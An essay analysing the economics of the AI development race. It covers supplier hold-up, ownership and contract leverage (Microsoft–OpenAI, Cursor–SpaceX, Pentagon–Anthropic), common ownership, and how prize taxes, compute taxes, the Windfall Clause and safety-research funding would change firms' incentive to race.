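A firm's bargaining power can change after it commits to one supplier. Suppose the firm must spend 35 adapting its software to the supplier's chips before they agree on the rent. The firm can't recover that money by walking away, so the supplier doesn't have to compensate it. With no other supplier, they split the gain of 60 as before, and the firm's 30 doesn't cover its 35. A firm that foresees this problem, which economists call hold-up, won't adapt its software, even though the deal would have left the two sides 25 better off in total.

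A long contract can solve this problem by fixing the rent in advance. At a rent of 50, the firm keeps 15 after paying for the software, and the supplier earns 10 more than it could elsewhere. But the contract limits what either side can demand later, so a supplier that wants safety conditions has to include them at the start or keep a right to cancel.

Suppliers can also become dependent on AI firms. If OpenAI stopped paying for the chips it rents from Oracle in Abilene, Oracle would have to find another customer for them. Anthropic's suppliers would probably hesitate to slow its growth, because that could leave Anthropic unable to meet its spending commitments.

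Fast revenue growth usually helps an AI firm in these negotiations if it has a choice of suppliers. In the example, suppose the firm could earn 200 instead of 100. With one supplier, the rent rises to 120 and the firm keeps 80. With a second supplier asking 50, the rent stays at 45 and the firm keeps 155. Growth also attracts new suppliers and investors. Anthropic once relied mainly on Amazon and Google, but it now has several other sources of chips and money, so it can more easily refuse a demand from either.

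When chips are scarce, however, a firm that grows and earns more also loses more each month it waits for them, so a supplier with chips ready now can still ask for a lot.

### What owners have done with their leverage

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how an AI firm can bargain its way out of dependence. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and later had the right to match any competitor's offer. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to match offers, losing a way to control where OpenAI got its chips.

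Microsoft used its position most visibly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The episode shows that a company with compute and money can overcome a board on which it has no vote. Microsoft used that power to keep OpenAI running as before. The board had not cited a particular safety problem, so Altman's return wasn't simply a defeat for safety.

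A contract to supply compute can lead to the supplier owning its customer. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several AI firms, agreed to use SpaceX's compute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, the agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee. SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it did not trust Elon Musk's businesses to follow its terms of use. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI added that its more capable models gave it greater responsibility for how customers used them.

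Cursor could manage without OpenAI. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, although he also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised more compute for its models in Cursor and that SpaceX was already training a new model with Cursor.

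OpenAI backed down. It extended access on 12 November, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the tool, by then called Grok Build. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their output, but that the companies gave no details. So OpenAI may have won a safety condition by threatening to leave.

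OpenAI also had commercial reasons for both decisions. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that leaving would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. Clubic cites speculation that OpenAI later wanted the extra revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent compute to OpenAI. Anthropic has also cut off customers when a rival was involved. AI Central's *Access Revoked* says Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and ended OpenAI's access two months later.

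Governments can use leverage to weaken safety limits as well as to strengthen them. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Losing the contract, worth at most $200 million, would not have hurt Anthropic much. The government then made a much larger threat by labelling the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth initially said no military contractor could do business with the company, a ban that would have covered Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of chips. The formal order was narrower, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

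OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's announcement. Having another supplier made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic for refusing. More competition among AI firms can therefore make it harder for any one of them to insist on a safety limit, just as competition among chip owners does.

### Would a chip owner want a slower race?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a chip owner withholding compute until an AI firm made its systems safer, though contracts are mostly private, so it may have happened without outsiders knowing. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint board to review new models before release. But in 2024 a former OpenAI employee told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, which Microsoft disputed at the time. Even if the board worked well, it would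 be a precaution two companies agreed on, not one a supplier imposed.

A chip owner may also make more money when its customers race. Suppose an owner makes a profit of 10 from each of three AI firms if they develop slowly, and 15 from each if they race. Racing also adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would leave the owner with nothing. If its other businesses are worth 50, slow development gives it a total of 80, while racing gives it an expected 85.5 (90% of 95), so it prefers racing. If its other businesses are worth 200, it prefers slow development, which gives it 230 compared with an expected 220.5 from racing.

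This suggests that Amazon or Microsoft would have more reason for caution than a company that mainly sells AI chips, such as Nvidia. But one supplier can't control the speed of the race alone. If it refused to sell, its customers might buy elsewhere, and it would lose the profit while facing much the same danger. Google's incentives are even more mixed, because it profits when Anthropic buys more compute but could lose its own lead if Anthropic uses that compute well.

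A slower race would not necessarily reduce chip sales. In Gan's model, a common rule moves compute from research to serving customers, so firms could keep using all their chips. Chip owners might accept such a rule if customers would pay enough for the extra service. They would have more reason to oppose a limit on total compute.

### Customers who pay for safety

Business customers may push AI firms towards some kinds of safety more readily than chip owners do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* imagines several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, that all use the same company's AI system. The model proceeds in four steps:

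1. The AI provider decides how much to spend on making its system safer.
2. Each business negotiates a fee for using it.
3. Each business decides how much extra safety training to pay for itself.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the businesses money. Safety training reduces these costs, although each extra round helps less than the one before. The provider's training helps every business, but a business's own training suits its needs better.

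Competition encourages the businesses to spend on safety because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Part of this spending is wasted for the industry as a whole, since some of the sales one business gains are lost by another. With plausible values for how similar the products are and how quickly training pays off, five competing businesses would each aim for about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profits.

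But more competitors don't always make AI safer. With the same values, moving from two businesses to five would lower each one's target for safety training by about 17%, because each would sell less and so gain less from reducing its costs. The provider, however, has more reason to improve its system when it has more customers, because one improvement helps them all. With enough customers, it may do all the safety training itself.

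The provider can still spend too little on safety because of how it bargains with customers. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each customer, it gets only half of what its safety work is worth to them. The customers together would pay for more, but each negotiates alone. In this model, adding rival providers lowers the fees but doesn't change how much anyone spends on safety.

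The paper's main measure of welfare counts the benefits consumers get from the products but leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, which an appendix adds. Safer products cost less to supply, so businesses sell more of them. If training cannot remove some of the harm from each sale, the extra sales can do more damage than the training prevents. Counting harm to consumers can therefore raise or lower the best level of safety spending.

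These pressures depend on customers noticing the danger. CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers, who often can't judge it. It also warns that outsiders may know little about AI that a company uses internally. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risk because a firm using AI to speed up its own research has no outside customer to object.

### Shareholders with stakes in several firms

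A shareholder who owns parts of several AI firms would lose less if one of them slowed down and another won than a shareholder in only the slower firm. Gan's model leaves out this common ownership, but it is simple to add. The extension below is not in Gan's paper, and nobody has tested it against the behaviour of real firms.

Suppose there are N identical firms, and each firm's managers give every rival's expected payoff a weight w, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they value it as much as their own). As before, V is the hazard that a month of delay removes, r is the discount rate, k is how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of everything the firms could own. One firm considers arriving a month later.

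1. The delay cuts the industry's hazard by V/N. The firm benefits, and so do its N − 1 rivals, whose benefit counts at weight w. The total benefit is [1 + w(N − 1)]V/N.
2. The firm gets its own money a month later, which costs r.
3. Its smaller chance of winning costs it k(N − 1)p/N. Its rivals gain the same amount between them, and the managers count a fraction w of that gain. The remaining cost is (1 − w)k(N − 1)p/N.

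The firm accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying both sides by N and then dividing by 1 + w(N − 1) gives the new bar:

**V ≥ [Nr + (1 − w)k(N − 1)p] ÷ [1 + w(N − 1)]**

This equals the original bar for a racing firm when w is 0, and r, the bar under a common rule, when w is 1. Common ownership lowers the bar because managers care less about taking the prize from a rival and more about the danger they create for that rival.

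The table uses Gan's baseline numbers. The probabilities for weights between 0 and 1 are rough estimates, interpolated from cases that Gan calculated.

| Weight on rivals (w) | Bar for a month's delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | about 62% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% | about 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | about 28% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% |

Even a modest weight makes a noticeable difference here, but only if all three firms apply it to both rivals. Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic gives only Google a reason for restraint, and only towards Anthropic. If Google's managers valued Anthropic's success at 13.7% of their own, Google's bar would fall from about 8.3% to 6.8%, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's would stay the same. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint, so only Google would slow down, and only slightly.

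It is hard to work out the weight from a list of shareholders. A common method, which Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), assumes that managers give each shareholder's interests a weight equal to its votes. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two rival companies. In the first, another investor owns 10% but has no stake in the second, and thousands of tiny shareholders own the rest. The fund and the other investor have equal influence, so the first company's managers would give the rival half as much weight as their own company. If the other investor sold its shares to thousands of small buyers, the weight would rise to 1, although the fund would still own only 10%. It seems unlikely that such a sale would change managers' behavior so much.

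The best-known evidence comes from airlines, many of which have the same large investment funds as owners. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared fares on American routes from 2001 to 2014 and estimated that common ownership raised fares on the average route by 3% to 7%. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which gave some airlines more owners in common for reasons unrelated to any particular route. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

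Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. Azar and colleagues' measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Dennis and colleagues found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. This is a strong objection because passenger shares and fares can move together for many reasons unrelated to ownership, such as a popular airline adding flights. The results also depended on assumptions about who controlled an airline during bankruptcy.

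Another doubt is how a fund would influence fares on a single route, since fund managers don't set them. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues (2023) suggest an answer in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*. They found that where competing firms had more owners in common, executives' pay depended less on their own firm's performance. If an airline's executives had less reason to compete for passengers, a fund would not need to tell them to raise fares.

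This explanation would apply poorly to most frontier AI firms. The founders who control the votes at Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent also own large stakes in those companies, so a common owner could not easily weaken their incentive to win. Investment funds will probably come to own shares in more of the leading firms now that SpaceX and Anthropic are public. Malik expects OpenAI to go public in 2027 (*OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage*). But if founders keep their special shares and OpenAI's foundation still appoints its board, the funds will have a financial interest in a calmer race but not the votes to bring it about.

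## Which taxes would change the incentive to race?

A tax could change AI firms' incentives without a shareholder vote. It could give each firm a share of its rival's success, or make winning less valuable compared with losing. Most taxes would do neither, because they take the same fraction of a firm's gains whether it wins or loses.

### Flat taxes and shared prizes

In the two-firm example, each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If a government took half of the firms' earnings, a firm facing a careful rival could expect 32 from rushing instead of 64, and 25 from being careful instead of 50. Rushing would still be the better choice. A tax of 10% or 90% would have the same result, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which one is larger. Economists call a tax neutral when it leaves people's choices unchanged.

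A tax that shares the prize works differently. Suppose the government takes a fraction s of the winner's prize and divides it equally between the two firms.

1. If both firms are careful, each expects 50, with or without sharing.
2. If A rushes and B is careful, their expected winnings total 80, so an equal share is 40. A expects 64(1 − s) + 40s, which is 64 − 24s. B expects 16(1 − s) + 40s, which is 16 + 24s.
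3. If both rush, each expects 32.

If its rival is careful, a firm will also be careful when 50 ≥ 64 − 24s, so s must be at least 14/24, or about 58%. If its rival rushes, the firm will be careful when 16 + 24s ≥ 32, so s must be at least 16/24, or about 67%.

| Policy | Rival careful: care / rush | Rival rushes: care / rush | What a firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 64 | 16 / 32 | always rushes |
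| Flat 50% tax | 25 / 32 | 8 / 16 | always rushes |
| 60% of the prize shared | 50 / 49.6 | 30.4 / 32 | copies its rival |
| 70% of the prize shared | 50 / 47.2 | 32.8 / 32 | is always careful |

These thresholds are equivalent to the ones for common ownership. When the firms share 58% of the prize, each keeps 71% of its own winnings and receives 29% of its rival's. Each firm therefore values its rival's winnings at 41% of its own, the same weight at which common owners could keep both firms careful.

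The tax revenue has to go to the firms for this to work. If the government spent it on schools instead, the loser would still get nothing, and the tax would be neutral again. Voters may not like taxing one AI company to pay its competitor.

### Taxing only the prize

A government could keep the tax revenue and still slow the race if losing firms had something else of value. Suppose each firm in the example also has a business worth 50, which it keeps unless there is a catastrophe. Against a careful rival, a firm expects 100 from being careful and 104 from rushing (80% of 130). Against a rushing rival, it expects 56 from being careful and 64 from rushing, so both firms still rush.

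Suppose the government taxes the prize at a rate t but does not tax the other business. Against a careful rival, care is worth 50(1 − t) + 50 and rushing is worth 64(1 − t) + 40, so care is at least as good once t reaches about 29%. Against a rushing rival, care is worth 16(1 − t) + 40 and rushing is worth 32(1 − t) + 32, so the threshold is 50%. A flat tax on both the prize and the business would not change whether care or rushing is worth more.

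The prize tax discourages rushing because a firm that rushes still risks its whole untaxed business, but for a smaller reward. It would do most to restrain a company like Google, and least to restrain a start-up that would be worth almost nothing if it lost the race.

Gan's model gives a similar result. In it, a firm's payoff is its chance of surviving, times a discount for delay, times the combined value of its expected prize and other holdings. A flat tax reduces that combined value by the same fraction at every speed, so it doesn't change how fast the firm chooses to go. A tax on the prize alone does affect that choice, because it lowers the prize's share of what the firm would own.

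In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times as large as each firm's other holdings. If three firms each hold 100, the prize is 300 and its share of the total is 300/600, or 0.5. Either of two taxes would halve that share:

- A two-thirds tax on the prize, with the revenue going to the public, leaves a prize of 100. Its share is 100/400, or 0.25.
- A 50% tax on the prize, with the revenue returned equally to the three firms, leaves a prize of 150 and raises each firm's other holdings to 150. The prize's share is 150/600, which is also 0.25.

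The threshold for a month's delay then falls from 8.3% to 4.5%. Gan reports that with a prize share of 0.25, firms would put 8.4% of their compute into research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 48.7%.

Gan does not model taxes, so the tax rates here go beyond the paper's results. In the table, the figures of 75%, 49% and 12% come from cases that Gan calculated, and the others are rough interpolations between such cases.

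| Tax on the prize | Bar if the public keeps the revenue | Probability of catastrophe | Bar if firms share the revenue | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 75% |
| 25% | 7.2% | about 68% | 6.4% | about 63% |
| 50% | 5.8% | about 58% | 4.5% | 49% |
| 67% | 4.5% | 49% | 3.3% | about 38% |
| 90% | 2.1% | about 26% | 1.5% | about 20% |
| 100% | 0.75% | 12% | 0.75% | 12% |

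A two-thirds tax would reduce the risk slightly more than going from three firms to two, which would lower it to 53%. Even a tax that took the whole prize would leave the risk at 12%, twice the 6% under a common rule, because each firm would still ignore most of the danger it created for the others.

These figures assume that no foreign rival escapes the tax, that firms race for money, and that they believe before the race begins that the government will collect the tax. If firms thought the government had only a 50% chance of ever collecting a two-thirds tax, it would affect them like a one-third tax, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 65% instead of 49%. Firms might well doubt that the government would collect it, since the winner would be rich enough to lobby for repeal.

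The benefit would also be smaller if racing is less dangerous than Gan's baseline assumes. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest for the prize entirely lowers it to about 10%. A two-thirds tax would achieve only part of that reduction.

A larger prize has the opposite effect. If the prize were nine times each firm's other holdings instead of three, its share would rise to 0.75 and the probability of catastrophe to 81%. A government that offered a large reward for building AGI first could therefore make the race more dangerous, unless the reward depended on safety.

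Tax collectors can see a company's profits but not its prize. A government could approximate a prize tax by charging a higher rate on profits above some level, but the effect depends on that level. In the example where the two firms also have other businesses, the loser earns 50 and the winner 150. A 50% tax on profits above 50 takes half of the prize, which is just enough to make being careful the better choice in every case. If the tax started at 100, it would take only a quarter of the prize, and both firms would still rush.

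### A pledge to give the prize away

The Windfall Clause, under which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits, can slow a race in another way. In the model by Bova and colleagues, firms put some value on the good causes that receive the money, so even a losing firm gains something from the winner's donations.

Their model starts from Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which enmity measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. Bova and colleagues add a "donation enmity", which measures how bad it would be for the prize to go to the chosen causes. A donation enmity of 0.4 means that a firm values money given to those causes at 60% of money it keeps. If the winner pledges a fraction τ of its prize, firms behave as if their enmity were

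enmity × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × donation enmity).

If firms put no value on the causes, donation enmity is 1 and the two brackets cancel, so the pledge acts as a flat tax and has no effect on safety. The choice of causes therefore affects safety as well as fairness, and firms would presumably value a cause more if they had helped choose it.

The next table applies the formulas to Bova and colleagues' main example. The example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a skill range of 2, and every firm's skill is public once the race begins. Donation enmity is 0.4, and winning safely without a pledge is worth 100.

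| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 23% | 57.8 |
| 18% | 0.44 | 20% | 57.5 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 15% | 57.5 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 4% | 59.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 60.0 |

The firms would rather pledge everything than pledge half, because a full pledge removes all the danger, which is worth more to them than the money they give away. A smaller pledge costs them money but leaves much of the danger. Under the original proposal's illustrative rates, a firm whose profits reached 10% of gross world product would donate 18% of those profits. In this example, donating that share would make the race only slightly safer and leave the firms slightly worse off than if they had not signed.

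A firm would not want to sign alone, because its rivals would gain from its promise without making their own. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. Firms then have a stronger reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With two firms, a full pledge benefits them as long as donation enmity is below about 0.42. With five, the limit rises to about 0.67, which means firms would sign even if they valued donated money only about a third as much as money they kept.

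Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who was ahead, but their formulas suggest that the leader in the example above often would. The leader can expect 60 under a full pledge. Without one, it would expect more whenever its lead was large enough for it to take precautions above 0.6, which would happen about 72% of the time. Some of those leaders would be safe anyway, but others would run up to a 40% risk of disaster. The lagging firm would still want the pledge, so the agreement would depend on a court that could hold the leader to it.

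If firms waited until everyone's skill was known, they could make a smaller pledge, and leaders would have less reason to withdraw from it. Suppose the leader would take precautions of 0.6 without a pledge. Donating 53% of the prize would then be enough to make full precautions its best choice, and would raise its expected payoff from 60 to 79. But waiting for this information is risky, because firms might not have time to negotiate.

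### Taxes on compute

A compute tax raises the cost of entering or staying in the race instead of lowering the reward for winning it. But safety research also needs compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A firm with better performance is more likely to win, but its system may also be harder to make safe.

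Whether a higher price makes the race safer depends on three numbers:

- α is the percentage by which safety improves when a firm uses 1% more compute for it.
- β is the percentage by which performance improves when a firm uses 1% more compute for that.
- θ is the percentage of safety that the firm loses when its system performs 1% better.

For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are 3 to 1, and a tax makes a firm cut its compute for both safety research and performance to a quarter of what it was. The cut in safety research halves the odds of safety to 1.5 to 1, but performance also halves, which makes the system easier to control.

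| θ | Effect of weaker performance on the odds | Odds after the tax | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 1 | × 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |

So a compute tax helps if more capable systems become dangerous faster than extra safety research can protect people from them. If safety research benefits more from compute, the tax makes disaster more likely and a subsidy would be better. Nobody has measured these two rates for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite early evidence that language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew, but a chatbot that gives fewer offensive answers could still be hard to control.

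The model also leaves out the possibility that slower progress would give governments and outside researchers more time to prepare, which would be a further reason to make compute more expensive. A government might try to tax only the compute that firms use for capabilities research, but firms would then have a reason to label that research as safety research.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough discount on compute for one firm always makes the race safe, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend freely on safety. A smaller discount can make the race more dangerous, because the favoured firm may spend more on performance or its rivals may cut safety to keep up.

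Subsidising the more careful firm is not always better. Suppose only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If one firm believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidising that firm is better than subsidising the rival, but if their beliefs differ only a little, it may be worse. If the firms instead differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the firm with less to lose, because the other won't cut safety as much when it falls behind. These results come from a computer search over many parameter values, not from general proofs.

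A tax with different rates for different firms has the same problem as a subsidy, because it gives firms with lower rates a relative discount. That could be an argument for taxing all firms at the same rate unless the government knows a great deal about each one.

### Charging firms for haste

A government could also charge firms for dangerous conduct itself. In the original two-firm example, a firm gains 14 by rushing if its rival is careful and 16 if its rival also rushes. A charge of more than 16, paid before the race ends, would make care the better choice whatever the rival does. That is more than four times the harm a rushing firm does to a careful rival through added danger. If the government collected the charge only from firms that survived, it would deter less and would have to exceed 25.

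*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models this kind of policy in a race with many rounds. Careful firms spend money on safety, while reckless ones develop faster and take more of the market. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, which has the same payoff structure, choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 points more per round whatever the rival did. A fine would have to exceed 1.4 points per round to remove the incentive to race, because the 100-point prize also rewards speed. According to Jensen and colleagues, the model's general result is that penalties and rewards can both reduce risk, but only penalties can cause overregulation and too little innovation.

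To match the common rule in Gan's baseline, a tax would have to charge a firm about 2.7% of its expected value for each month it brought its arrival forward. This figure is another extension of the paper. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, the charge would be about $37 billion for each month gained.

To collect the charge, a government would have to know how fast each firm was going, and the same problem makes a speed limit hard to enforce. But the charge might be easier to pass than a speed limit in the United States. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while other laws often need a larger one to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

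### How the actual proposals compare

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, criticise lawmakers for debating which tax to adopt before deciding what it should achieve. Most current proposals aim to share wealth, help workers or protect people who live near data centres, and few would make winning the race less attractive.

| Proposal | Effect on the reward for winning | Other effect on the race |
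|---|---|---|
| Stock tax at one rate | almost none | makes it costlier to raise money by selling shares |
| Excise tax that rises with unemployment | probably none | reduces money available for research |
| Tax on compute or data centres | little | makes both safety and capability research dearer |
| Token tax on sales to customers | little | could move chips from customers to research |
| Progressive profit tax | lowers it if the top rate is high and starts low enough | depends on foreign cooperation |
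| Windfall Clause | lowers it if firms value the causes | needs every competitor to sign |

Bernie Sanders's proposed stock tax is close to a neutral tax. It would take half of every large AI company's shares, including those of later entrants, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Private shareholders would own half as much of each company whether it won or lost the race, so the tax would give companies no reason to race less unless the public fund holding the shares used its votes to slow them.

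The rule that a company must match any later share issue with an equal number of shares for the Treasury would discourage investment funded by selling shares. Suppose a company worth 1,000 sells new shares for 100 to build a data centre. Normally its existing owners gain if the data centre adds more than 100 to the company's value. Under this rule it would have to add more than 200, because half of any added value goes to the Treasury and the new investors still expect shares worth 100. Firms could avoid the problem by borrowing or reinvesting profits, so the rule would mainly slow those that depend on selling shares.

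The bill could make more firms depend on outside investors. It would bar an AI company from sharing finances with companies outside AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Google could no longer use advertising revenue to fund its AI business. If separation also halved what each firm in Gan's model held besides the prize, the prize's share would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and firms would race harder.

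A House bill from Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and other Democrats would put an excise tax on major AI companies and raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbed, as Fortune (2026) reports. The rate would depend on unemployment, not on which company was ahead. A firm that put people out of work by moving faster would raise the tax for its rivals as well as itself, so it would pay only part of the increase it caused.

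Data-centre taxes have more political support. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has drafted an excise tax on data centres' gross revenue, with a higher rate for centres that hyperscalers use. He has not set the rates, but Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

A company owes a revenue tax before subtracting any costs, so even a low rate can take a large share of its profit. If a data centre keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, a 10% revenue tax takes half of that profit unless the owner can raise its prices. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some places. Owners would probably pass part of the cost on to AI firms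 that rent from them. Google and Meta use many of their chips themselves, so the tax could fall more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic unless the law assigned a taxable value to that internal use.

Several proposals would also stop data centres from using bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. Cato calls this treatment neutral, and a simple example supports that. Suppose a company buys chips for 100, earns 110 from them a year later and pays tax at 25%. If it can deduct the cost immediately, the chips cost it 75 after tax and it keeps 82.5 of what they earn. That is a 10% return, the same as it would earn without the tax. If it has to wait a year for the deduction, its return falls to 7.5%. Ending the immediate deduction would therefore discourage investment in chips, mainly by companies with enough profit to use it.

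The effect on the race might be small, however. Senator Mark Warner's version would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres, which would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to an estimate cited in Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). That is about $3 billion a year, while AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion. Akin thinks Congress could pass this kind of change more easily than Wyden's excise tax.

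Taxes on electricity could affect the incentive to race even less directly. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They expect such taxes to encourage more efficient training, which would save power without necessarily slowing research. Companies might also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

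A token tax on sales might even speed up research. If the tax made serving customers less profitable, a firm with spare chips could use them to build its next system instead. But the firm would also have less revenue to pay for that work, so the overall effect is unclear.

A progressive profit tax comes closest to a tax on the prize. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues for one for a different reason, which is that AI could shift income from workers to the owners of capital, whom governments tax less. Across the OECD, taxes and social contributions average 34.9% of the cost of employing someone, while the statutory tax rate on corporate profits averages 20.2%. A moderate increase in the corporate rate could make up for lost taxes on wages. But slowing the race would take a much higher rate on the largest profits, because in the extension of Gan's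 model, even a 25% tax on the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 68%.

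## Would tax revenue buy safety?

A tax too low to slow the race could still pay for research that makes AI safer. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), so a 1% levy on that investment would have raised about $7 billion. The money would buy less safety if firms responded by cutting their own safety spending or by taking advantage of safer systems to develop AI faster, as they might.

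### What firms will pay for

Alignment research is only partly a public good, because a firm can keep a technique secret or use it to improve its own products.

Customers already give firms a reason to fix some faults in their models, such as inventing facts or obeying malicious instructions hidden in an email. Firms have less reason to study dangers that have not appeared yet, or to develop theories that would help their rivals just as much. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to outside researchers. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company saying that such researchers can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

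In principle, society should keep funding research until the next project would cost more than its total benefit to everyone, a rule economists call the Samuelson condition. A firm stops sooner because it counts only its own benefit. Suppose each project costs 10 and publishes results that help three firms equally, and each new project helps less than the last.

| Project | Benefit to each firm | Benefit to all three firms | Benefit to everyone else | Total benefit |
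|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| Second | 6 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Third | 3 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A firm acting alone would pay for the first project at most, and might wait, hoping a rival would pay instead. A single owner of all three firms would pay for two. Society would do best with three, since the third is worth 19 in total. In this example, concentrated ownership would therefore produce more safety research than competition, but still too little.

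### How much is worth spending?

The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate the right amount. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines people who face one risk of extinction at the end of a decade and can spend part of their income to reduce it. If s is the share of income they spend, the best s satisfies

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

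Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, people should spend about 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk (0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018).

Jones's main calculation lets the effectiveness of spending change as the amount rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to the welfare of future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

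| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with random inputs. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs, people should spend at least 1%, but in 33% they should spend nothing, because the risk was low or the money did little to reduce it.

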